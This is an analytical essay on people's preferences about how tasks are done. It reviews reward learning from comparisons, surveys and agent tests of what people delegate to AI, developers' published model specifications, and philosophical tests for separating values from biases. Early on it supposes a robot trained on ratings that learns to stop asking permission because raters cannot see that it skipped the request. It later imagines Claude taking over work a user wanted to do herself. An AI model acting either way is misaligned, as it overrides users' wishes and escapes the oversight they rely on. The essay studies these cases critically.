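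Their analysis concerns what the program can't see, but a similar argument applies to raters. If two processes look identical to a rater, her answers can't depend on which one took place, no matter how many comparisons she makes. Suppose she sees only the cleared desk and the time taken, and asking for permission adds a minute. She will choose the robot that didn't ask, because it was faster and she can't tell that it didn't ask. A system trained on her choices would learn to stop asking, even if permission matters a great deal to her.

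The rater and the program both need the relevant information. If the rater can read a log of the robot's requests but the program can't, her choices will appear partly random in the program's data. If only the program has the log, she can't take its contents into account when she chooses. No rating Alex gave his books could express his preference for real notes, although he could easily state it.

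### Telling and showing

People could tell a system what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with choices. Their 267 participants made 13 choices between lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 used either a participant's choices or their instructions to predict 13 further choices by that participant.

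| What the model received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two well-chosen lottery choices were enough to match the written instructions. The instructions fell short mainly because people wrote them poorly; AI-written ones did about as well as the choices. Results varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46 percent and instructions for 28 percent, with the rest tied. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56 percent correctly picked which one it was, a rate statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

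This experiment probably understates the value of instructions for process preferences. A lottery consists only of prizes and probabilities, and the participants' choices varied both, but an ordinary record of choices may contain nothing about the process. If the cook's assistant has only seen her choose between lamb and beef, no number of these choices will reveal that she wants to do the cooking, though she could tell the assistant in one sentence. But people also leave things out of their instructions. Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover, because it didn't occur to her to forbid it. Similarly, someone who has always been asked before her papers were thrown out might not think to say that she wants to be asked.

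When instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries and the model received both, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49 percent. If someone writes that she wants to make her own decisions but keeps handing them over, the choice of model may therefore affect how much she gets to decide.

### Adding reasons to comparisons

Raters could also explain each choice in a few words. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) developed a method that uses such explanations to separate features that always occur together.

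Suppose the robot that asked first also left the desk neater in every comparison, and the owner chose it nine times in ten. The best-fitting reward gap is again about 2.2, but any way of dividing it between asking and neatness fits equally well. If the program divides it evenly, a messy robot that asks will score the same as a neat one that doesn't.

If the owner adds "because it asked first", a language model turns her words into a direction in the space the program uses to represent behaviour. The program then splits its description of each robot's behaviour into a part along this direction and a remainder. It adjusts the rewards so that the first part explains her choice. In the stricter version of the method, it also makes the remainder contribute equally to both robots' scores, so asking accounts for the whole 2.2.

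Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube in each task was always the same colour during training, and the test swapped the colours. With two training tasks, the stricter version raised the share of correct rankings from 60 to 82 percent for picking up the cube and from 82 to 94 percent for placing it. With four tasks, it helped in two, made no difference in one and did slightly worse in the other. It still helped when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons.

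For process preferences, people's reasons might show which of several explanations lies behind a choice, such as whether the cook loves cooking or has a false belief about the machine. But a computer generated all the choices and reasons in these experiments, and its reasons always matched the rule behind its choices. A person's reasons may be sincere but wrong, as when someone who cooks out of habit says she does it because she loves cooking.

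## Surveys and agent tests: how people want AI to do their tasks

Researchers can also ask people directly which tasks they would hand over to an AI. Someone who wouldn't hand over any of a task may love doing it or may expect the AI to do it badly, so these surveys need to distinguish between these reasons.

### Handing over everyday tasks

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Its 45 scenarios covered nine areas of life, with five scenarios for each, and each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from every area. Participants rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

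| Area of life | Example of a task | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding or creating recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Workplace | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Planning workouts | 1.95 |
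| Creative work | Writing stories and articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

Across all areas, 15 percent of answers were "the entire amount" and 16 percent were "none". For mental health, 32 percent were "none".

People who wanted a lot of help with learning were probably imagining a tutor, since nobody learns to speak Spanish by having an AI practise it for them. One such respondent wanted the AI to "adapt to my level and track my progress".

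Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each of several factors related to these answers, holding the others constant. Participants had rated, from 1 to 5, how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully do the task. Each extra point of worry was associated with handing over 0.077 points less (95 percent interval 0.034 to 0.120), and each extra point of trust in the AI with handing over 0.473 points more. Extremely worried people would therefore hand over about 0.3 points less than people with no worry, and people with complete trust about 1.9 points more than people with none. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference.

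The fulfilment estimate is the survey's closest measure of an intrinsic process preference, because it compares people who trust the AI equally. It may be too low, because the calculation also held constant how much people wanted the AI to take the lead. Someone who finds a task fulfilling would presumably want to lead it herself, so this adjustment probably removes part of the effect. The estimate is also an average over all 45 tasks, including ones like sorting receipts that hardly anyone does for their own sake. But a worry about fulfilment need not be a preference for the activity itself. A cook who fears dull evenings without cooking is worried about how she will feel, and another hobby might keep her evenings just as interesting.

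### Keeping the last word

Participants willing to delegate at least a little to AI also described how they wanted it to do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66 percent described the AI helping or working alongside them, 48 percent described it carrying out the task, and 26 percent described both. One participant would let the AI act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Another wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and consider it a common preference.

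However, only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly reserved a right to review, choose or decide. This is probably an underestimate, since the question was about how the AI should do the task and many people may have assumed they could say no. It also left out everyone who wanted no automation at all. But the survey doesn't show how many people would insist on the final decision if asked directly.

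The answers show why a single scale from "none" to "the entire amount" is too crude. Approving an appointment takes a few seconds, so someone who wants to approve every appointment could reasonably say the AI should do nearly all the work. A system that learned only her position on the scale might stop asking for her approval.

### Workers and experts

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, put similar questions to 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 tasks that people do on computers, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Both groups used a five-level Human Agency Scale:

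- H1: The AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: The AI needs minimal human input to do its best.
- H3: The AI and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: The AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: The AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

H3 was the workers' most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations, and editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 percent of tasks, the same amount for 26.9 percent, and less for about a quarter. The experts were judging the AI of early 2025 and would probably give lower ratings today, which would widen the gap unless workers have changed their minds too.

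Shao and colleagues treat the workers' answers as the level of involvement they want. But they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about performance. A worker who chose H3 may simply have expected the AI to make mistakes, and an expert who chose H1 may have known more about what it could do. Much of the gap between workers and experts could therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do.

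Another question in the survey is better evidence of what workers want. It asked how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do the whole task. On average, workers favoured this for 46 percent of the tasks, but for only 17 percent of those in arts, design and media. One worker in that sector welcomed AI for research but added, "I create my design by myself." Workers were less keen to automate tasks that they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or that made them fear for their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, and the survey may have strengthened them by asking people to think about enjoyment and job security just before they answered.

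### Which reasons would survive a reliable AI?

Shao and colleagues also recorded workers talking about how they imagined using AI, and 28 percent of the workers expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45 percent didn't trust the AI's accuracy or ability, 23 percent feared losing their jobs, and 16 percent felt it lacked human qualities. The last category includes worries about losing creative control or a say in decisions.

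These motives would respond differently to better technology. Suppose an editor insists on checking every line of a manuscript herself, for one of four reasons:

| Her reason | If the AI proves as reliable as she is | If her job and pay are secure | If the publisher answers for all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI might miss errors | Disappears | Stays | Stays |
| She might lose her job | Grows | Disappears | Stays |
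| She has to answer for the result | Shrinks | Stays | Mostly disappears |
| She values editing | Stays | Stays | Stays |

A reliable AI makes the second fear worse because she becomes easier to replace. It only partly helps with accountability, since she has fewer errors to answer for but may still have to justify to the author changes she didn't make. She may also believe that a person should take responsibility for the text, and then a promise from the publisher's lawyers won't satisfy her.

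"Reliable" also has to mean more than accurate. Wheeler and colleagues asked participants whether the AI might serve its provider's business goals instead of their own needs. An agent that makes no booking errors could still steer people towards airlines that pay commission. Proof of its accuracy would not reassure anyone who suspected this.

Wheeler and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of how much reluctance would remain if everyone trusted the AI completely. Average trust was 3.0 out of 5. Raising it to 5, with nothing else changed, would raise the average amount people would hand over from about 2.1 to 3.0, which is "a lot" but not "the entire amount". This calculation assumes that trust makes people willing to delegate, but people who want to be rid of a task may instead talk themselves into trusting the AI. The average could also reach 4 only if everyone chose the top answer.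 Lower trust accounts for less than half of the gap between mental health and travel, so people may have other reasons for wanting to keep a journal themselves.

The survey asked people who wanted little or no automation why. The options included the consequences of a mistake, a wish for human oversight, the personal nature of the task and enjoyment of it. Those answers would have been more useful here than any calculation from trust, but Wheeler and colleagues don't report them.

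### What people actually hand over

Neither survey required participants to give anything up, unlike the laboratory experiments that measured what people would give up for the right to decide. Participants also judged imaginary agents, and they may feel differently after using a real one for a month.

Shao and colleagues compared workers' wishes with records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use. Shao and colleagues suggest that early adopters, concentrated in certain jobs, dominate the records. Occupation size also matters, since ten small occupations would account for little use even if everyone in them were enthusiastic about AI. And some workers may have wanted an AI to complete whole tasks, which chatbots often couldn't do then. The mismatch is therefore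 weak evidence that workers don't want the automation they say they want.

The records and the survey also come from different people, so they can't show whether a worker who says she wants to keep a task actually keeps it. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to hand over slightly more of it (0.16 points). Using AI may have reassured them, or they may have used it because they were already willing.

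There are reasons to expect a gap in either direction. Dykstra and colleagues found that people were more willing to give up investment choices that they had to think about, so someone who says in a survey that she wants to plan her own budget may hand it over once she sees how much thought it takes. But people can also regret delegating. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which young professionals felt less accomplishment at work when ChatGPT took away the challenge.

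### Testing whether agents adapt

Someone who has delegated a task may still care how the agent does it. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents adapt to such preferences. It covers 14 attributes of an agent's behaviour, each with two or three settings (31 settings in total). One attribute is how often the agent asks for confirmation. A user may want it to ask before every action, once for each group of related actions, or never. Other attributes include how much the agent explains, whether it waits for instructions and what it does when a tool fails.

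The test has three steps:

1. A language model plays a user who has a computing task, such as renaming a file, and one of the 31 settings. It has to reveal the preference through its behaviour, for example by getting impatient when the agent asks for confirmation, without stating it.
2. The agent carries out the task. It uses special tools to explain itself or ask for permission, so the log records how it dealt with the user as well as what it did to the file.
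3. Four language models read the log and rate the interaction from 1 to 5 on several measures. For the user's preference, they compare the agent's behaviour with the sequence of steps that such a user should get.

Li and colleagues ran four models as agents, with and without a sample of earlier interactions from which to infer the user's preference. With the sample, the average score for matching the preference rose from 3.28 to 3.88, or 18.5 percent. Scores for the user's overall experience rose by 7.6 percent, and the agents also did the tasks more accurately. The improvement in matching preferences ranged from 4 percent for Kimi K2 to 32 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. For most models, it was largest for preferences about transparency and smaller for those about initiative or recovering from failures.

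Some of this improvement may not come from the user's history. The agents that received the history also received different instructions, which told them to infer preferences and warned that unnecessary questions would lower their scores. Giving agents the same instructions with a different user's history would separate the two effects. Li and colleagues also used the four models they were testing as judges. Individual judges agreed only moderately, though their average was more reliable. Five volunteers who rated 20 interactions broadly agreed with the models, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.78.

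Simulated users have one advantage over real ones, which is that the experimenters know their preferences, having assigned them. Nobody can look up why a real person cooks by hand. But simulated users can't show how many real people have each preference, what they would give up for it, or whether they would reveal it as clearly.

Simulated users also have no motives. A simulated user requires the agent to ask before every action because its instructions say so, whereas a real user might require this because she distrusts the agent or because she wants to make the decisions herself. Real users with these two motives would behave alike at first, but after a hundred faultless tasks the distrustful user might be glad if the agent stopped asking, while the user who wants to decide would not. An agent could score well on this test without learning which kind of user it was working for.

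None of the 31 settings covers a user's wish to do part of the task themselves, so an agent could get full marks for how it consulted the cook about dinner without letting her do any of the cooking.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the latest version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

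The five core values in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI describes faithfulness to intent as the foundation and defines it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

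The value of human agency doesn't quite protect the cook, because it concerns her abilities, and she would still be able to make a stew if a machine made dinner every night, at least until she got out of practice. Faithfulness to intent fits her case better, if the model finds out what she wants. The new Spec has a subsection on how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's preferences, which is close to the skill that Li and colleagues tried to test.

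The values can also conflict. If a student asks for a finished translation, faithfulness to intent seems to favour providing it, while human agency may favour helping her translate the text herself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

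Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The constitution's first priority is that Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including decisions to shut it down. This protects a process because it applies whenever the people deciding have the right to decide, whether or not Claude expects a good result.

The constitution also covers users' autonomy, which an unofficial *Glossary* of its terms explains as respect for people's right to make informed decisions about things "within their life and purview". The cook's dinner clearly falls within her purview. The editor's case is harder, because her publisher may think it has the right to decide who checks the manuscript.

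In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that it generally prefers broad principles to specific rules because rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a rule that Claude must always ask before deleting a file would annoy a user who wants it to work silently. But Anthropic concedes that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few absolute ones for high-stakes matters. A user who wants Claude to respect her way of working therefore has to rely mostly on its judgment.

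Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, a commentary published by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, objects that the constitution gives users no rights or safeguards and no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. If a user wanted to do some work herself but Claude took it over because it judged that this would help her more, the constitution would give her no way to appeal.

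## Philosophical argument: tests for telling a value from a bias

An assistant that takes over work someone wanted to do herself needs a reason to think she was wrong to want it. Economists and philosophers have proposed several tests for telling values, which others should respect, from biases, which others might correct. Most of these tests were designed for preferences over outcomes, so they need some adjustment to apply to preferences over how outcomes are brought about.

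### Changing things the other way

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that many people who oppose raising human intelligence by safe medical means simply favour things as they are. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap. About 90 percent kept what they had, although the gifts were assigned at random. Bostrom and Ord don't treat this as a clear case of status quo bias, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts.

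Their test applies to someone who thinks that raising a quantity would make things worse. If she thinks that lowering it would also make things worse, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few levels in a wide range have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did. If she has no explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

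Suppose the cook makes dinner by hand four nights a week and wants neither three nights nor five. She can easily explain that she picked four because a fifth night tires her out and with only three she misses cooking by hand. When people set a level themselves, they choose one that suits them. The test is more powerful when history or nature set the level, as with the number of signatures campaigners need to force a referendum, or average intelligence.

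Bostrom and Ord accept several other explanations, including the cost of changing and the risk of an unexpected disaster. Americans, for example, might reasonably keep their units of measurement because of the cost of switching, even if metric ones are better. To check whether costs and risks explain a refusal, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment would exactly offset it. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise unless someone prevents it. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to keep things the same. They would then be accepting the higher intelligence they refused at the start, along with its costs and risks.

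The test is hard to apply to process preferences because it needs a quantity that can go up or down, and entering the experience machine is a yes-or-no decision. The nearest substitute is De Brigard's version, which swaps the starting point, but it doesn't settle whether people have good reasons to care where they start.

Some process values also have a natural best level. Bostrom and Ord point this out about equality: making an average person better or worse off makes society less equal. Similarly, a citizen who believes in one vote each will object whether her town gains or loses votes, which is no reason to suspect her of status quo bias. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one way of meeting its burden of proof.

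They also mostly set aside the possibility that a situation's value depends on how it came about. Failing their test is therefore a reason to doubt someone's beliefs about consequences, but it is much weaker evidence against a preference that was never about consequences.

### Discarding confused choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rely on people's choices but exclude some. They divide each choice situation into the available options and a frame, such as which option is the default. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. If she chooses coffee over tea whatever the default, coffee is better for her. If she chooses between tea and juice according to which is the default, her choices don't rank them.

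Bernheim and Rangel then discard choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, when traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car, so Bernheim and Rangel would look instead at what the visitors do when they notice the traffic. They define a mistake as a choice that someone makes in a confusing situation and contradicts in clear ones. Evidence of confusion could come from a quiz or even a brain scan, but they would use it only to decide which choices count, never as a substitute for those choices.

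If a cook wrongly believes that the machine makes a worse stew, a good test is to ignore what she did before she learned the truth and look at what she does afterwards.

The method gives no answer when people fully understand two situations and still choose differently. Suppose someone picks cake at lunch but would have picked fruit the day before. Her earlier choice may be wiser because the cake was out of sight, or her later one because she could tell how much she wanted it. Asking her which choice should count doesn't help, since her answer is another choice, and someone would have to decide whether it counts. Going by the majority of her choices doesn't help either, because she may see things most clearly in the rarer situation.

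For process preferences, the harder problem is telling which features belong to the option and which to the frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that a feature belongs to the option if it stays the same when someone else does the choosing. A car's color passes this test, but "the car I chose" becomes "the car they chose" when an official decides, so they would treat the identity of the chooser as part of the frame. Otherwise, they argue, a person's own choices would give the official no guidance, because an official could never provide "the car I chose". They let other analysts draw the line elsewhere, but drawing it where they suggest excludes the wish to decide for oneself by definition, without showing that the wish is a mistake. Bernheim takes up the same difficulty in his later work on Norma, whose choices don't reveal whether she wants to be the one choosing.

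### Explaining the cause and asking again

One can also explain to people why they have a preference and see whether they keep it. The statistician Leonard Savage did something similar to himself in the 1950s, when he considered two pairs of gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing;
- an 11 percent chance of $500,000, or a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000.

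Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first pair and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. Together these choices violate the independence axiom, which the mother also violates when she prefers a coin toss to giving either child the treat.

He then imagined each gamble as a hundred numbered lottery tickets. In each pair, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the other 11 matter. On those 11, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage decided he preferred the sure money, changed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error.

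In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people would do the same. They showed 110 participants six principles of consistent choice, including transitivity and independence. For each principle, participants decided whether to let the experimenters use it to make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. About 85 percent accepted each principle. To check whether people would accept any rule at all, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included reversed versions, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 10 percent accepted these.

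Participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a principle broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between their choices and a principle they had accepted, and let them change the choices, drop the principle, do both or change nothing.

| Principle | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
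|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Choosing the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed versions | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47 percent as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Participants may have left some conflicts unresolved only because they were tired. They left 31 percent unresolved at their first opportunity and 40 percent at their last, though that difference could be due to chance.

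The support is weakest for independence, the rule that matters most here. Participants changed their choices to fit it only about a third of the time. In a simpler online version of the study with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24 percent. The figures for a reversed version of the rule were 31 and 22 percent, so people changed their choices to fit a silly rule as often as a sensible one. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to change their choices to fit independence than to drop it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. So people who change their minds after an explanation have not always thought it through.

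The experiment also gave participants no reason to care about the process. Sen's polite guest, who won't take the largest slice of cake, breaks another of the six principles. Participants who broke that principle with lotteries changed their choices 78 percent of the time. But the guest could explain her choices by her manners, a reason that doesn't apply to choosing between lotteries.

Learning the cause of a preference should weaken it only when the explanation undermines something the preference depends on. If the cook learns that she loves cooking because her father praised her for it as a child, she has no reason to stop. But she does have a reason if she learns that she cooks only because she believes a false rumour about the machine. The person explaining can also influence her answer, so a machine salesman and a cookery teacher would probably get different answers.

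### Checking whether life goes better

Someone might keep a preference no matter how much is explained to her and still be miserable whenever she gets what she wants. Many behavioural economists therefore distinguish the preferences that explain people's choices from how well off people are. The studies of Swiss voters and self-employed workers test process preferences by how well off people are.

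The result depends on what counts as a life going well. If only feelings count, Alex can't be better off with real handwritten notes that he could never tell from fakes, so the answer is fixed before anyone collects data. If contact with reality also counts, a researcher needs some other reason for including it. Well-being is also hard to measure. Bernheim argues that attempts to measure it directly face serious conceptual difficulties. When people report their own happiness, they also give more weight to whatever they are thinking about, so a survey that asked about voting rights before life satisfaction might make the rights look more important than they are.

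### Is there an inner chooser?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea, which talk of correcting preferences may suggest, that everyone has a true preference underneath their errors. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a person as a perfectly rational chooser whose decisions are distorted by faulty psychology, and that no psychological theory supports the existence of such a chooser.

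Their main example is Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine a version of Joe, called SuperReasoner, with complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may have no single correct way to weigh one against the other. If reasoning leaves the two unranked, he can take whatever is at the front without error. So Joe's habit need not be a mistake, and there may be no hidden preference to discover.

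They also describe an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at about $7 when selling it but at about $3 when choosing between the mug and money. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is wrong. Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing.

Bernheim and Rangel's method partly avoids the objection because it doesn't rely on hidden preferences. However, it would leave Joe's cake and fruit unranked, and will often provide no basis for advice. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that their framework withstands Sugden's criticism once we rethink what this kind of economics is for. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, defends the field more broadly.

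Infante and colleagues also criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman for endorsing the correction of preferences. After he replied, they acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

A defender could also define Joe's corrected preferences as those he would have if his attitudes were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to his present ones. A friend might help him reach them by pointing out his inconsistencies. This definition assumes nothing about what goes on inside Joe's head, so it seems a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner person, but it doesn't guarantee a single result. A student could make her two prices for the mug consistent by lowering one or raising the other, and neither change is obviously smaller.

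Sugden (2021) would rather give people opportunities than try to work out what they really prefer. He puts opportunity before both welfare and people's perceptions of their own agency. On that view, the plaintiff who told her story to a judge in an empty courtroom, after the lawyers had settled, got something less important than a real chance to affect the result, however satisfied she felt.

For process preferences, the objection is strongest when the framing of the question seems to create the preference, as with Joe. It is much weaker when someone wants to make her own decisions however the question is framed, because we can observe that preference without having to reconstruct it.

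### Five cases compared

Nobody has put all five of the following preferences through all four tests, so several entries are judgments based on related evidence.

| Preference | Reversal | Confusion | Endorsement | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having a vote | Passes for equal votes; less clear for the exact extent of voting rights | Passes, unless people overrate their influence | Probably passes | Disputed |
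| Deciding for oneself | Needs testing on people who start without the right | Mostly passes | Probably passes | Depends on the decision |
| Staying in reality | Partly passes, since many answers change with the starting point | Partly passes, since some people worry about things the story rules out | Probably passes | Fails if only experience counts |
| Choosing differently when an option is the default | Fails if people only want to leave things alone | Unclear | Depends on the reason | Unknown |
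| The longer cold-water trial | Doesn't apply | Fails | Probably fails | Fails on total pain, passes on remembered pain |

The men's choice in the cold-water experiment comes closest to a clear case of bias, since they seem to have relied on a misleading memory of the pain. The reversal test can't detect this error because neither trial was the status quo. Each test can detect only certain errors, so passing one is weak evidence that a preference is free of bias.

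Even here, the well-being test gives different answers for total pain and remembered pain. If the longer trial had been a medical treatment, the better memory might have made patients more willing to return for the next one, and a doctor could reasonably have chosen the longer treatment for that reason.

The effect of defaults is probably the least settled case, because some participants may want to have actively chosen while others may have misread the screen. Only the first group could stand by their choices after hearing about the experiment, so classifying the average participant's response as a value or a bias would be wrong for one of the groups.

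The endorsement and well-being tests conflict most clearly over deciding for oneself. A mother may hate having to decide whether her child should have a risky operation, and still refuse to let a stranger decide. She would feel better if someone else decided, but she thinks the decision is hers to make. Asking how she expected to feel can often resolve such conflicts. If she kept the decision because she thought it would reassure her, and it didn't, she has learned something that could change her mind. If she never expected to feel better, her distress doesn't show that she made a mistake.

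The preference for staying in reality raises the same conflict, and more information will not resolve it. A person can refuse the experience machine while knowing that life inside would feel better. Whether her refusal is an error depends on whether anything besides experience matters, and no test for bias can determine that.

### Does the process itself count?

Suppose a cook's preference for making her own stew survives every check. She knows it would be identical to the machine's, wants to make it whatever the default, and still wants to after learning where the wish came from. Is her preference a reason to let her cook, even if the machine would save her an hour and leave her feeling just as good?

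Those who would respect preferences over how outcomes are brought about can point out that nobody has to justify preferring lamb to beef. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices may deserve respect simply because they are choices, not because they are evidence of something deeper. If so, it is hard to see why a choice about who cooks should count for less than one about what to eat. Every justification has to stop somewhere, and a hedonist asked why pleasure matters will also run out of reasons.

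Hedonists reply that a process matters only through how it makes people feel. People with broader outcome-based views might value the existence of a great novel as well as the pleasure of reading it, but on a strict version of such a view, it makes no difference who wrote it. Someone with the strict view would not object to Nozick's result machine, which produces whatever a person would have achieved herself.

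People may care about processes because those processes tend to produce good outcomes. Fair hearings tend to catch errors, and people who make their own decisions can use knowledge that others lack. Once people learn that these procedures work, they may come to want them for their own sake, even in a laboratory where the payoffs are equal either way. The preference would then be a sensible habit applied where it no longer serves its purpose.

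Many process preferences may well begin this way, but that doesn't show they are mistakes. Pleasure has a similar history. As Bostrom and Ord note, a taste for sweet food helped our ancestors survive when calories were scarce, and evolution favours reproduction over happiness. Hedonists don't conclude that pleasure matters only as a means to having children, so they need a further argument for treating processes differently.

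The usual claim is that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience. Many people find this obvious, but anyone who thinks that Alex is better off with the real notes rejects it, so it can't serve as a neutral test. Whether the claim is true is the central question in the dispute, and it is a philosophical question that better surveys won't answer.

A stronger argument for outcome-based views is that a fair process can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose a hospital has ten doses of a drug for twenty equally ill patients. Ten people live if the staff treat the first ten to arrive, but only nine live if they hold a fair draw, because one dose spoils during the delay. Very few people would hold the draw. Fairness therefore can't have unlimited weight, but it could still have some. If the draw only took ten minutes of the staff's lunch break, most people would probably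 want it, even if the patients would never learn how the hospital chose.

Hausman, as Infante and colleagues report, makes a different point, that satisfying even a well-informed preference is not the same as making someone better off, because people sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. That seems right, but it leaves open whether others should respect the preference. A climber may gain nothing by refusing bottled oxygen, but it would still be wrong to slip some into his mask. Hedonists can usually agree that such choices should be left alone, because they expect people to know their own lives best and to resent interference.

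The two sides disagree about cases where the person will never find out, as when the cook's family secretly swaps her stew for the machine's. A hedonist has to say that she loses nothing. This is hard to accept, because she has told them what she wants, she isn't confused about anything except the swap itself, and they have to keep it secret only because she would object. A hedonist could reply that we are uneasy because secrets tend to come out in real life, but the unease remains when we stipulate that this one won't. Considered preferences about one's own life therefore seem to deserve some weight of their own, though the argument doesn't show how much.

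### When the preference is about other people

A process preference can also restrict what others do. The cook might want her grown-up son to cook by hand in his own kitchen. Even if her preference passed every test for bias, he could reasonably ignore it.

Bostrom and Ord discuss the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement partly because he thinks parents should be open to "the unbidden", the traits in their children that they didn't choose. He seems to want parents to have less influence over such traits than they have now, so he isn't defending the status quo, and Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass their test. But other parents would have to live with the restriction, so having an unbiased preference isn't enough to justify it. He would need an argument about what is good for children or what parents owe them.

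Giving such preferences full weight would let large groups override people's choices about their own lives. Suppose a man would gain 5 units from entering the experience machine, and ten neighbours who hardly know him each dislike the idea by 1 unit. The total is negative, so he would have to stay out. A thousand neighbours could keep him out even if each disapproved only slightly. His children are in a different position, because losing their father would harm them whatever they think of the machine.

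Some procedures, however, bind everyone. A town can't set one bus timetable both by a vote and by order of the transport office, so some residents will have to live with a method they didn't want. It seems fair to count each resident's preference equally, since all of them are subject to the result. By the same reasoning, an employee has a claim to a hearing before her dismissal, even though it restricts her boss, because the dismissal happens to her. A stranger who merely likes the idea of well-run companies has no such claim.

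People can also set conditions on their own dealings. A diner who eats only hand-cooked food can avoid restaurants that use machines. Those restaurants may lose money, but other people can still choose machine-cooked food, which they couldn't do if she had the machines banned.

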